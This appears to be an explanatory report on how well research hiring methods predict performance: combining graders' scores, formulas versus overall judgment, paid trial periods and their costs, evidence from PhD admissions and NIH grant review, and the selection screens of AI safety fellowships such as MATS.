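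A correlation also doesn't show whether one grader is harsher than the other, so the group should compare the graders' average scores too. Here both average 12 out of 20. The comparison matters most if the graders later split the answers between them and each answer gets only one grade.

The formula for combining two selection methods also gives the benefit of adding a second grader. If each grader's scores have a validity of .30 and the two sets correlate at .54, their average has a validity of .34. If they correlate at .90, the average has a validity of only .31, and the second grader's time is probably better spent on something else. High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are valid, however, because two graders who both reward fluent prose will agree very well.

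### Fixed formula or overall judgment

A group can combine task scores and interview ratings with a fixed formula or by weighing everything to reach an overall judgment. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples to compare the two methods. The average correlation with job performance was .44 for formulas and .28 for overall judgment. At those values, the higher-ranked of two random candidates performs better 65% of the time with a formula and 59% of the time with overall judgment. For performance in training, the correlations were .31 and .16. The experts making the judgments knew the jobs, and many had more information about the candidates than the formula used.

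The gap of .16 for job performance may somewhat overstate the advantage of formulas. In many of the studies, researchers chose the weights that best fitted the same people whose performance they were predicting. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for this, and under their strictest adjustment the advantage vanished for two of the five outcomes they studied. However, five of the job performance samples used equal weights, which can't be fitted to the data. The formula did better in all five, averaging .33 against .23 for judgment. A small employer can more safely expect a gap of about .10.

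People seem to lose accuracy because they are inconsistent. A selector may put great weight on past achievements for one candidate and on the interview for the next. Researchers can work out the weights a selector uses on average and apply them to every candidate, and this simple model usually predicts better than the selector does. The selector's opinion about what matters is therefore useful, but it is best to ask for it once, before anyone has seen the candidates.

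Defenders of judgment reply that jobs change and that small employers lack the data to build a formula. Kuncel and colleagues answer that changing the weights does little to reduce a formula's accuracy unless a weight goes from positive to negative, and that an employer without data can take weights from published research or several experts.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied what happens when managers can overrule a test. Fifteen firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work, adopted a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire anyone, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

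Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that these managers had traded length of stay for productivity. If they had made exceptions mostly because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have been better, so the results suggest that bias or mistakes are a better explanation.

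This wasn't an experiment, and the data did not include job offers. If a manager's green applicants turned down offers, the manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location. The jobs are also very different from research. A senior scientist interviewing someone in their own specialty probably learns more that a test can't capture than these managers did, so discretion may do less harm in research hiring. That is a guess, though, and a biased interviewer would also believe it.

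The case for overriding a formula with judgment is strongest when there is a rare and relevant fact about the candidate. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Suppose that N, whose task score was middling, turns out to have written the software that runs half of the group's experiments. This bears directly on the job, and too few applicants have done anything similar for the formula to include it. An interviewer's feeling that N is unusually sharp is a weaker reason to override the formula, because interviewers feel this way about many candidates and the interview rating already reflects it.

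The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' samples could also act on unusual facts, and they still did worse overall, so exceptions need some controls. The group could require anyone who proposes an exception to write down the fact behind it and have a colleague check it. It could also cap the number of exceptions. In later theoretical work, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, Alex Frankel found conditions under which such a cap is a firm's best policy. With twelve places to fill, a cap of one or two would still allow an exception for N.

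## What does a paid trial period reveal, and what does it cost?

A trial period is days to months of paid work, after which the employer decides whether to make a lasting offer. It can show what a two-hour research task can't, such as how someone handles a project that goes wrong in its third week. There is very little direct evidence on how well trials predict later performance, though a trial looks like the best possible work sample because the candidate does the job itself.

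The validity figure usually cited for job tryouts is .44, which Sackett's team excluded from its review. It is an average of 20 correlations from the petroleum industry. Hunter and Hunter reported it in 1984 without giving the number of workers or any measure of how much the results varied.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) describes tryouts that also differ from research trials. The employer hires people with minimal screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall below a set standard. A research group usually offers trials only after tests and interviews, when the remaining candidates are much more alike, so the tryout validity of .44 would be a poor guide even if it had better support. On Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding either a tryout or a job knowledge test to a cognitive test raises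 validity from .51 to .58, and the job knowledge test costs far less.

In Schmidt and Hunter's experience, supervisors dislike dismissing mediocre workers, so they gradually lower the standard for passing the tryout. This may be less of a problem if the job ends automatically unless the employer makes an offer.

### When one supervisor judges twice

Hunter and Hunter had expected tryouts to have a validity higher than .44. They suggested that the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects every rating of them, had made the tryout ratings less reliable. If the reliability of those ratings was .60, then a perfect measure of performance during the tryout would have a validity of .57 (.44 divided by the square root of .60). But an employer has to decide using the imperfect ratings, so it can't count on a validity of .57.

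The halo effect can also make a trial look more predictive than it is. If the same supervisor rates someone during the trial and again a year later, both ratings include that supervisor's personal view of them. Suppose real performance in the trial correlates .50 with real performance later, ratings have the reliability of .65 found in the recent meta-analysis, and a supervisor's personal view at the trial correlates .80 with their view a year later. The two ratings would correlate about .33 if different supervisors gave them, but about .60 if the same supervisor gave both. The standard correction for noise in the later rating would then raise .60 to .75, although the trial rating's correlation with real later performance is only .40.

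Performance ratings do seem to persist from year to year. Kahn and Lange (2010), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, studied 20 years of records on managers at one large firm and found that their ratings in successive years correlated at about .6. They attribute much of this to raters repeating earlier ratings, perhaps because a worker keeps the same boss or because a boss who changes a rating has to justify it.

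Supervisors may also favor people they chose. In a 1988 field study, Schoorman found that supervisors at a large public organization gave higher ratings to staff they had helped to hire and had wanted than to staff they had played no part in hiring. They gave somewhat lower ratings to people hired against their advice. The study had no independent measure of performance, so the supervisors might have been good at choosing.

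*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) compared managers' ratings of employees with experts' grades in a laboratory experiment. Each participant playing a manager recommended one candidate for hiring, then managed that person, a candidate they had passed over, and a third employee assigned from the start. All three employees answered questions about a short business case, and three outside experts graded their answers. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either rated their own choice too high or rated the person they had passed over too low, compared with the experts. In three versions, the employee assigned from the start showed the same bias.

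A research group should have someone who didn't choose the trialists grade their final reports, with the names removed if possible. Asking colleagues for ratings helps less if they know whom the boss favored.

What supervisors rate also matters. Hunter and Hunter describe a 1981 study of 140 managers by Klimoski and Strickland, in which supervisors' ratings of performance correlated .38 with performance ratings three years later, while their ratings of potential correlated only .08. This is some of the closest evidence available on how well observed work predicts later work, though some managers may have had the same supervisor both times. It suggests that at the end of a trial, supervisors should judge the work the person did and give less weight to how promising the person seems.

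### How fast employers learn about workers

Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated from pay data that employers' initial errors about workers' productivity fall by half within three years. The data came from a survey that followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 and included their scores on a cognitive test. Lange assumed that employers didn't see the scores, so if employers gradually discover who is able, pay should track the scores more closely as careers go on.

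That is what happened. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, repeated the analysis with more years of data. Among people with equal schooling, a difference of one standard deviation in test score went with almost no difference in pay at the start of a career. By their estimate, the difference eventually approaches 17%. The share of the initial error that remains after t years is

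(1 − k) / (1 + (t − 1)k)

where k is the share of the variation in one year's signal about workers that comes from lasting differences between them, with the rest coming from luck and other noise. For this group k is about .25, so a quarter of the error disappears in the first year and half in three years. For Americans born between 1980 and 1984, k is only about .11, and halving the error takes about eight years. Estimates for Norwegian men range from one year to seven, depending on whether they rest on schooling or on test scores.

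If information arrives evenly through the year, the formula implies that three months removes about 8% of the error for the older American group and 3% for the younger one. A trial should remove more, because staff watch the trialist closely and because pay may adjust long after a boss has formed an opinion. The economist Lisa Kahn estimates that outside firms reduce their error about a worker by only a third as much as the current employer does in the same period. Even if a trial removed three times as much as the 8% figure, or about 24%, most of the error would remain.

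Kahn and Lange found that managers' productivity at the firm they studied kept changing unpredictably, so the firm had to keep learning about each manager even late in a career. A judgment that was accurate in the third month would have become less accurate with time. The firm also seemed to know a lot about its managers' abilities from the start, which would leave less for a trial to reveal.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

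Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used long trials on a large scale when it recruited research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser describes the process in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests and an interview, which was usually also remote. Open Philanthropy then invited those who did best to a three-month in-person trial, with a salary, health insurance, and help with housing and moving. Anyone who didn't get an offer at the end would receive three months of severance.

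Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 began it that September. Nearly all of them worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of the organization's farm animal welfare program. They also did at least one project suited to their specialty, and attended seminars and a forecasting workshop. Open Philanthropy hired four people after the trial. It hired a fifth without a trial because that applicant had done so well on the work tests.

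In most cases, staff felt they could judge a candidate well only after about two months. Muehlhauser doubted that better tests could cut this much below four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to the organization, so staff couldn't show trialists a finished example or say exactly what good work would look like. A group with well-defined projects might need less time. Two months is how long staff took to become confident, and nobody has published a check on whether they were right. That would be difficult to check because Open Philanthropy never saw how the other eight would have done as employees.

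The trialists found the program more stressful than staff had expected. There were too few guides and training materials, and it was unclear how staff would evaluate each person and project. Some tasks were frustrating and revealed little. Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't run another trial of this size soon, and would instead try out far fewer people each year, with a program designed for each.

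The trial mainly tested whether people could do the job right away with little training. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the candidates Open Philanthropy turned down could excel there in the future. An employer with better training materials might have hired more of the same applicants, so some of the money for a long trial may be better spent on writing those materials.

### The cost of a better decision

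Hunter and Hunter estimated that choosing federal workers by tryout would be worth $12.49 billion a year more than hiring at random. They called the figure unrealistic because it left out people's pay during the tryout and the social harm of firing some of them. For a small employer, these factors can determine whether a trial is worthwhile.

Suppose a research group wants to hire four people and gives trials to twelve, at a salary of $104,000 a year (all figures in this example are invented). The trials last either three months or a week. Benefits, moving and lodging cost $10,000 per person for the long trial and $1,500 for the short one. Supervisors spend 65 hours on each person in the long trial and 10 in the short one, at $100 an hour. Designing the projects takes 200 hours for the long trial and 40 for the short one. As at Open Philanthropy, people who do the long trial and get no offer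 receive three months' pay. Each person in the long trial also produces work worth $5,000 to the group.

| | Three months | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $312,000 | $24,000 |
| Benefits, moving and lodging | $120,000 | $18,000 |
| Supervisors' time | $78,000 | $12,000 |
| Designing projects | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Severance for eight people | $208,000 | – |
| Value of work produced | −$60,000 | – |
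| Net cost | $678,000 | $58,000 |

The long trial costs about $170,000 for each person hired, but without a trial the group would still have hired four people, choosing those with the best scores on its tests and interviews. The trial is useful only when it leads the group to hire someone better than one of those four. If the long trial does this twice and the short one once, the cost per improved hire is $339,000 for the long trial and $58,000 for the short one. Extending the trial from one week to three months then costs an extra $620,000 and improves one more hire.

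Schmidt and Hunter put the value of a one-standard-deviation difference in performance at 40% of salary or more, which here is at least $41,600 a year. If each better decision brings in someone one standard deviation better who stays four years, it is worth about $166,000. At that value, only the short trial is worth more than it costs. The long trial would be the better choice only if the difference in performance were worth about one and a half times the salary each year. This is possible in research, where the best people may produce far more than the average.

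The weakest assumption is the number of hiring decisions the trial improves. A noisy trial can also lead the group to reject a good candidate in favor of a worse one, and each mistake cancels some of the benefit.

The group could save most of the money by offering trials only to people it is unsure about. It might hire its top two candidates outright, as Open Philanthropy did with one applicant, and give the next four three-month trials for the two remaining places. Under the same assumptions, this would cost about $222,000. The group would miss a tenth-ranked candidate who was actually the best, but that should be rare if its earlier tests are any good.

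### One week or three months

A longer trial averages out more luck. If a rating of one week's work has a correlation r with long-run performance, and luck in one week is unrelated to luck in the next, then the average of n weekly ratings has a correlation of

√(nr² / (1 + (n − 1)r²))

If r is .30, the correlation is .53 after four weeks, .66 after eight, and .75 after thirteen. The first month is therefore the most informative. In practice the later weeks add even less than this, because a trialist who was given an unlucky project or an unsympathetic supervisor in the first week usually still has the same project or supervisor in the tenth. Two shorter projects under different supervisors may reveal more than one long project.

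A one-week trial is more like a long work sample. It can show whether someone writes clear code and asks sensible questions, but a newcomer may spend half the week learning the group's software. Most people can also work unusually hard for a week. Three months gives staff time to see whether a trialist learns from criticism and gives up on an idea that isn't working. (Many research fellowships last about this long and serve partly as trials.)

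### Who can accept a trial

A three-month trial usually means leaving a job. At Open Philanthropy, one in three trialists got a job at the end. Suppose someone with those odds resigns to take a trial and would need five months to find other work if they weren't hired. Without severance, they would lose an average of 3.3 months' pay (two thirds of five). Three months of severance reduces this to 1.3 months. Severance is the largest cost in the example after pay, but without it the group would mostly attract people with savings or no job to lose, who aren't necessarily the best researchers.

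Pay makes a trial possible for more people, but not for everyone. A parent may be unable to move to another city for three months, even with a generous housing allowance, and people who need a visa may not be able to take part at all. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants said they would need a visa to work in the United States, as did 30% of the 58 who did best on its tests, and Muehlhauser says visas were fairly difficult to get that year. A week of remote work is easier to fit around a job or a family, although some employment contracts and visas forbid even that.

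Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign that it may have lost fewer good candidates to its demanding process than it had feared. But this figure leaves out anyone who read about the three-month trial and never applied. Muehlhauser thought that seven of the 17 people invited to the trial might well not have applied without personal encouragement, so others like them may not have applied because nobody encouraged them.

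People an employer turns away after a trial have spent months showing what they can do, but other employers usually can't see the results. To test what happens when they can, *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) reports an experiment in which Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, either detailed or brief. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

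Pallais argues that firms hire too few inexperienced people because the firm pays to find out how good they are, while the workers get the benefit once the information is public. The same may be true of trials for junior researchers, although Pallais studied online work, which is very different from research. After its 2018 hiring round, Open Philanthropy offered to connect some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants with other employers. A research group could also give each unsuccessful trialist a detailed written evaluation and let them decide whether to share it.

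## Can selectors predict who will be good at research?

In most jobs that psychologists have studied, a supervisor can tell within a year how well someone is doing. Research is harder to judge because a researcher may produce only one or two important results in five years, and those depend partly on the project and the supervisor. The most useful evidence comes from PhD programs, which select people for research and can later look up what they published, and from funding agencies, whose reviewers rank research proposals.

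### Choosing a measure of success

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed all 280 students who entered a group of biomedical PhD programs at the University of North Carolina from 2008 to 2010. By July 2016, they had published an average of 1.45 first-author papers, and 28% had published none.

When students publish so few papers, luck can account for much of the difference between them. Suppose each student has a steady underlying rate of publishing, and chance determines when each paper comes out. Chance alone would then produce a variance (the square of the standard deviation) equal to the average number of papers, 1.45. The actual variance was 1.96, so luck would account for about three quarters of it. Even a perfect measure of the students' underlying rates would correlate only about .51 with their paper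 counts. Real publishing is less random than this, because students aim for the one or two first-author papers that their programs require, so .51 is only a rough guide.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the laboratory rather than the student. Supervisors differ in funding, management and how much they publish. Researchers can rarely separate these effects from the student's ability, because few students share a supervisor.

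Counting papers also ignores their quality. Hall and colleagues gave a review article the same weight as a report of new findings. Economists sometimes weight articles by journal instead. Grove and Wu's *The Search for Economics Talent* (2007) uses an index that gives 100 points to an article in the *American Economic Review* and 4.7 to one in *Economic Inquiry*.

How well a test predicts success in research can depend on how success is measured. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a standard admission test for graduate programs in the United States. Psychologists who pooled decades of studies in 2001 found that scores on its quantitative section had an average observed correlation of .25 with faculty ratings of students, but only .08 with research productivity. Tests in the student's own subject had a higher correlation with productivity, at .17. Tests of specific knowledge also predict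 performance relatively well in other jobs.

### Following students after admission

UNC's biomedical program receives about 1,300 applications a year, interviews about 300 people and enrolls about 85. Hall and colleagues grouped the students by how many papers they went on to publish and compared their applications. They found no significant differences between the groups in GRE scores, undergraduate grades, months of earlier research experience or interview ratings. The interview ratings came from about five faculty members, who each talked with the applicant for half an hour.

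Only the recommenders' ratings differed. Each applicant had three recommenders, typically former research supervisors, who chose one of five labels from "exceptional" to "below average". The 78 students with the best average ratings averaged 1.92 first-author papers, while the 100 with the weakest averaged 1.14. These averages imply a correlation of about .2.

The study was too small to rule out similar correlations for the other inputs. Only 142 students had usable interview ratings, and with a sample that size, a true correlation of .15 between those ratings and output would go undetected more than half the time. Still, people who watched a student work for months plausibly know more than people who talked with the student for half an hour.

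There is little evidence on recommendation letters from other programs. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) describes a meta-analysis in which letters weakly predicted success in graduate school. Letters added little predictive value beyond grades and test scores, though they slightly improved predictions of who would finish the degree. Most of the meta-analysis's estimates were based on five or six studies.

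Part of the difficulty is that referees mean different things by "exceptional". A study of economics PhD admissions from 2013 to 2019, whose abstract appears in niepelt.ch's *Economics PhD Admissions*, found that evaluations were more informative when they came from referees who wrote several letters. One possible reason is that a committee can compare a referee's candidates with each other. (These referees were also more highly ranked economists, which may be the real explanation.)

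*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,659 graduates of 80 programs that train doctors to do research. It also covers, in more detail, 593 people who had graduated from or left the programs at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. College grades, admission test scores and time between college and the program, alone or combined, did not predict who finished quickly or who later worked in a research-oriented workplace. In the smaller group, the admissions committee's overall score, which took account of letters and interviews, didn't help predict how many papers students published or which students left without both degrees, as 70 did.

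These results are less damning than they sound. Brass and colleagues treated an AUC of .70 as the lowest acceptable level of prediction. By Salgado's conversion, a structured interview with a validity of .42 would have an AUC of about .69, just below that level, if an employer split performance at the middle into good and bad. Some of the outcomes also reflect what people wanted, since a doctor who enters private practice may have been capable of research. Brass and colleagues suggest that the scores of accepted applicants may have covered too narrow a range, and that publications probably depend more on the mentor and the project than on grades or test scores.

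### The dispute over test scores

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that GRE scores at Vanderbilt University predicted first-semester grades and some parts of the supervisors' final evaluations, but not first-author papers, research grants or who finished the PhD. The analysis covered 495 students, with paper counts for 271. The students' quantitative scores averaged 693 out of 800, with a standard deviation of 67, compared with more than 100 among graduate applicants in general.

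*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that studies in highly selective programs can't show how people with low scores would do. A Vanderbilt program for students from underrepresented groups provided a small natural experiment. Starting in 2007, it admitted 32 people without considering their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st percentile to the 91st. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the 28 who completed a PhD and concluded that the data could rule out even a mild relationship between scores and later success.

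The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers estimated that students who scored 20 percentile points higher on the quantitative section published 15% more papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. Over a gap of 60 points, 15% compounds to 52%. The true difference could also be zero, and higher scorers were somewhat less likely to win fellowships. With 28 people, the study is too small to determine whether the scores predict research success. It does show that a program can select on letters, statements and interviews, ignore the GRE, and still get good results, since these students published about as much as those Vanderbilt admitted in the usual way.

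### Following everyone who applied

Grove and Wu avoided much of the problem by following applicants whether or not they got in. They took all 344 people who had applied to one of the top five economics PhD programs in 1989 and looked up their publications 17 years later. Two thirds had completed a PhD somewhere. Among the 174 PhD recipients with complete files, 70% had published at least one journal article and 18% had published in one of four leading journals.

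Two members of the admissions committee had rated most of the applicants. Applicants whose total rating was one standard deviation higher were 15 percentage points more likely to publish at all and 9 points more likely to publish in a leading journal. These differences correspond to correlations of roughly .33 and .24.

Some of the individual inputs also predicted who would publish at all. An extra 50 points on the quantitative GRE was associated with a chance of publishing that was 7 percentage points higher, and a letter from a well-known researcher with one that was 23 percentage points higher. Having attended a prestigious college made no clear difference once Grove and Wu allowed for the other inputs. None of these inputs clearly predicted publishing in the leading journals, but the committee's ratings did. The committee had read the transcripts and letters, which Grove and Wu hadn't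 seen, so its judgment may have captured something the simpler data missed.

A statistical formula using only the simpler data matched the record of who published slightly better than the committee's ratings did, and combining the two worked best. But Grove and Wu tested the formula on the same 174 people they had fitted it to, which inflates its apparent accuracy, so this is weak evidence for preferring formulas to judgment in choosing researchers.

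The ratings may also have helped cause the success they predicted. Applicants with high ratings were more likely to enter a top-five program, where good training and connections could help them publish. A well-known recommender can also bring an applicant opportunities. The correlation of .33 therefore probably somewhat overstates the committee's ability to spot talent, though nobody knows by how much.

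### How well experts rank research proposals

Grant review resembles grading a work sample. Reviewers read an applicant's research plan and judge whether the work is worth doing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. It then mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

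In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants in the same field and year with similar track records, a reviewer score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

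*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores had an AUC of only .54 for identifying grants with above-median citations, and they explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among those at random.

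The two analyses found nearly the same correlation, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Grants in the full data received an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment for field or track record, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer citations, or about 54. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of .09. The share of variance that Fang and colleagues report, 0.78% before rounding, also corresponds to a correlation of .09.

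The disagreement is therefore mostly about which question to ask. Li and Agha estimated how average output changes with the score, which matters to an agency that funds thousands of grants. Fang and colleagues asked how well scores separate one good application from another, which is closer to the problem of an employer with three strong finalists. Leaving out the poorer scores cut the spread of scores by almost half, but citations fell more steeply with each point among the best-scored grants, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

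Smaller studies had found no correlation. One covered more than 400 grants, too few to detect a correlation of .09 reliably. Another covered 1,492 grants, which should usually be enough to detect a correlation of that size, so its result is harder to dismiss.

None of these studies could include rejected proposals. The standard correction for range restriction would raise a correlation of .09 among funded grants to about .25 among all applications. That estimate is probably too high, because the relationship was flatter among grants with poorer scores. Even so, reviewers are likely to be better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

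The NIH also makes exceptions. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, and staff presumably funded them for some special reason. These grants did better than expected from their scores. The NIH's record is more encouraging than that of the managers who overruled a hiring test in low-skilled service jobs, perhaps because the NIH made exceptions so rarely.

Experts can judge finished research without knowing who did it. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that, in an experiment at a major academic conference, hiding authors' names eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, and the reviewers' scores still predicted later citations and publications. A research group that grades papers or research tasks anonymously should therefore lose little accuracy.

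### What studies of admitted students can miss

Range restriction is especially severe when a program lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. At Vanderbilt, applicants with low GRE scores had to excel in some other part of the application. Those admitted were therefore unusual, and we can infer little from their success about how low scorers in general would do.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that test scores and recommenders' ratings are unrelated among applicants, and that each correlates .30 with later research performance. A program adds the two and admits the top 18%, about the share UNC offers places to. Among the admitted students, test scores and ratings correlate at −.66, because most students who are low on one are high on the other, and each correlates only .09 with performance. The usual correction, based on the narrower spread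 of test scores alone, raises the correlation between test scores and performance to just .11.

If researchers then measure performance by counting papers, the correlation of .09 falls to about .04, given the rough ceiling of .51 from the UNC data. In a sample of 280 students, chance typically moves a correlation by .06 in either direction. A study like the one at UNC would therefore probably find no clear correlation, even though the test had helped the program choose better students.

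Range restriction and noisy measures could therefore explain most of the weak prediction among admitted students. But they don't show that any particular input works, because a useless test would produce the same null result. The inputs with the best support are the recommenders' ratings at UNC, which predicted output even among admitted students, and the committee's ratings in economics. Quantitative and subject tests have some support, but mostly as weak predictors.

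Personal statements predict very little. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* cites correlations of .13 with graduate grades and .09 with faculty ratings, and no improvement in prediction when statements are added to test scores. Months of research experience also predicted nothing at UNC, but nearly all the students had a substantial amount, so the result is weak evidence about applicants with none. None of these studies gave applicants a research task, so the case for using one still rests mainly on evidence from other jobs.

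Much of what researchers produce is public, which gives research employers an advantage over most others. The group with 240 applicants could keep everyone's scores and look them all up five years later, including those it turned away. If scores on its task had a true correlation of .30 with research performance, the group would detect the link more often than not with a sample of that size, even using a measure as noisy as paper counts.

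## How do AI safety organizations choose researchers, and do their screens work?

AI safety organizations choose researchers largely through research tasks and paid fellowships. The studies of graduate admissions tested neither method, but MATS has compared several years of applicants' scores with its mentors' choices and with their later evaluations of the people who got in.

### What applicants have to do

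MATS fellowships last twelve weeks. Each fellow joins a stream, which is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, every applicant wrote two answers of 200 to 600 words, named two referees, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced on the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, took one or two tests of research judgment and coding. The coding test took three to five hours. Applicants then applied to individual streams, whose mentors often add their own interviews and tasks. Applications closed in early September and offers followed in November.

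The fellowship is also a trial for further funding. MATS grants 6- to 12-month extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, and it reports that more than 80% of those who apply get one (MATS, 2026).

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), runs a separate admissions process for his MATS stream. His 2025 call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 would then get five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would go on to twelve weeks in person. Nanda wants to find promising people rather than those with the best credentials,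 and five of the eight fellows in an earlier cohort had almost no experience in the field. He still calls his assessment of applicants "super noisy". A realistic task followed by a short trial fits the evidence from other jobs well, though judging people in pairs makes it harder to tell who did what.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do four months of safety research with mentors from the company. Anthropic says it selects fellows through an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it full time. At the 2026 US stipend of $3,850 a week, four months costs about $67,000 per fellow. If 35% join, Anthropic spends about $190,000 in stipends for each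 person hired, excluding computing costs of up to $60,000 per fellow. That would be expensive if the program's research had no value.

METR, which measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, hires staff directly. METR's *Careers* lists a coding screen, take-home tasks, technical and behavioral interviews, and a paid trial of about two days, and most candidates do some or all of these. In 2024 the last step was usually a trial of a few weeks, according to METR's *Research Assistant*.

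GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, describes its selection process in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. The process starts with a written application, followed by a 20-minute abstract reasoning test, a paid remote work test, and an interview with reference checks. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship and manages applications for Anthropic's program. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists an initial screening, a coding test with reference checks, work tests, and finally an interview.

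Three quarters of the MATS fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full time in AI safety. These figures can't show whether the screens work without comparable figures for rejected applicants. Some of those applicants probably found similar jobs, and the fellowships also train people and introduce them to employers. Anthropic's 35% hiring rate is a little more informative because Anthropic watched the fellows for four months before deciding. But it reflects Anthropic's opinion at the end of the fellowship, not how the new staff performed later.

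### Predicting whom mentors will choose

The most detailed evidence is an unsigned analysis of MATS applicants, dated 10 May 2026. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 got offers.

A language model graded the applications. On the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a composite score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. Half of the technical grade was for machine learning engineering, and the rest was split between software engineering and mathematics. MATS reduced the research grade by 15% or 40% if the applicant's experience was less closely related to the work of the streams they wanted to join.

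The composite largely determined who reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the 1,683 empirical applicants into fifths by score. The rates below imply these numbers of people:

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the last stage | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those who reached it |
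|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

(The last stage had 791 people on this track, more than the 600 in the summary, partly because some entered by other routes.)

The composite's AUC for predicting whom mentors would rank was .82 in the whole pool and .68 in the last stage. The .82 is nearly meaningless. Suppose MATS had admitted people to the last stage strictly by score, and the score had then been useless for predicting whom mentors would choose. The 147 people mentors ranked would still have outscored all 892 who never reached that stage and, on average, half of the 644 whom mentors saw but didn't rank, which is enough to give an AUC of .79.

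The .68 shows that applicants' scores are related to mentors' choices. With 19% of last-stage applicants ranked, it corresponds to a correlation of about .25. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because many low scorers reached the last stage through a recommendation or some other special strength and were better than their scores suggested.

Even a perfect AUC would only mean that the composite agreed with the mentors, who rank people before seeing any of their work in the program. If the mentors saw the scores, some of the agreement also comes from mentors following them. When MATS did the analysis, the summer 2026 fellows had no mentor evaluations yet, so MATS could not yet test whether the composite predicted good research.

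Mentors also disagree about what they want. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that the typical correlation between the composite and a stream's own ranking was about .20, but it exceeded .50 for some streams and was negative for others. Streams working on interpretability favored mathematics and research skills, while those working on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm) favored software engineering and soft skills. Using a single score for all streams limits how well it can predict for any one mentor.

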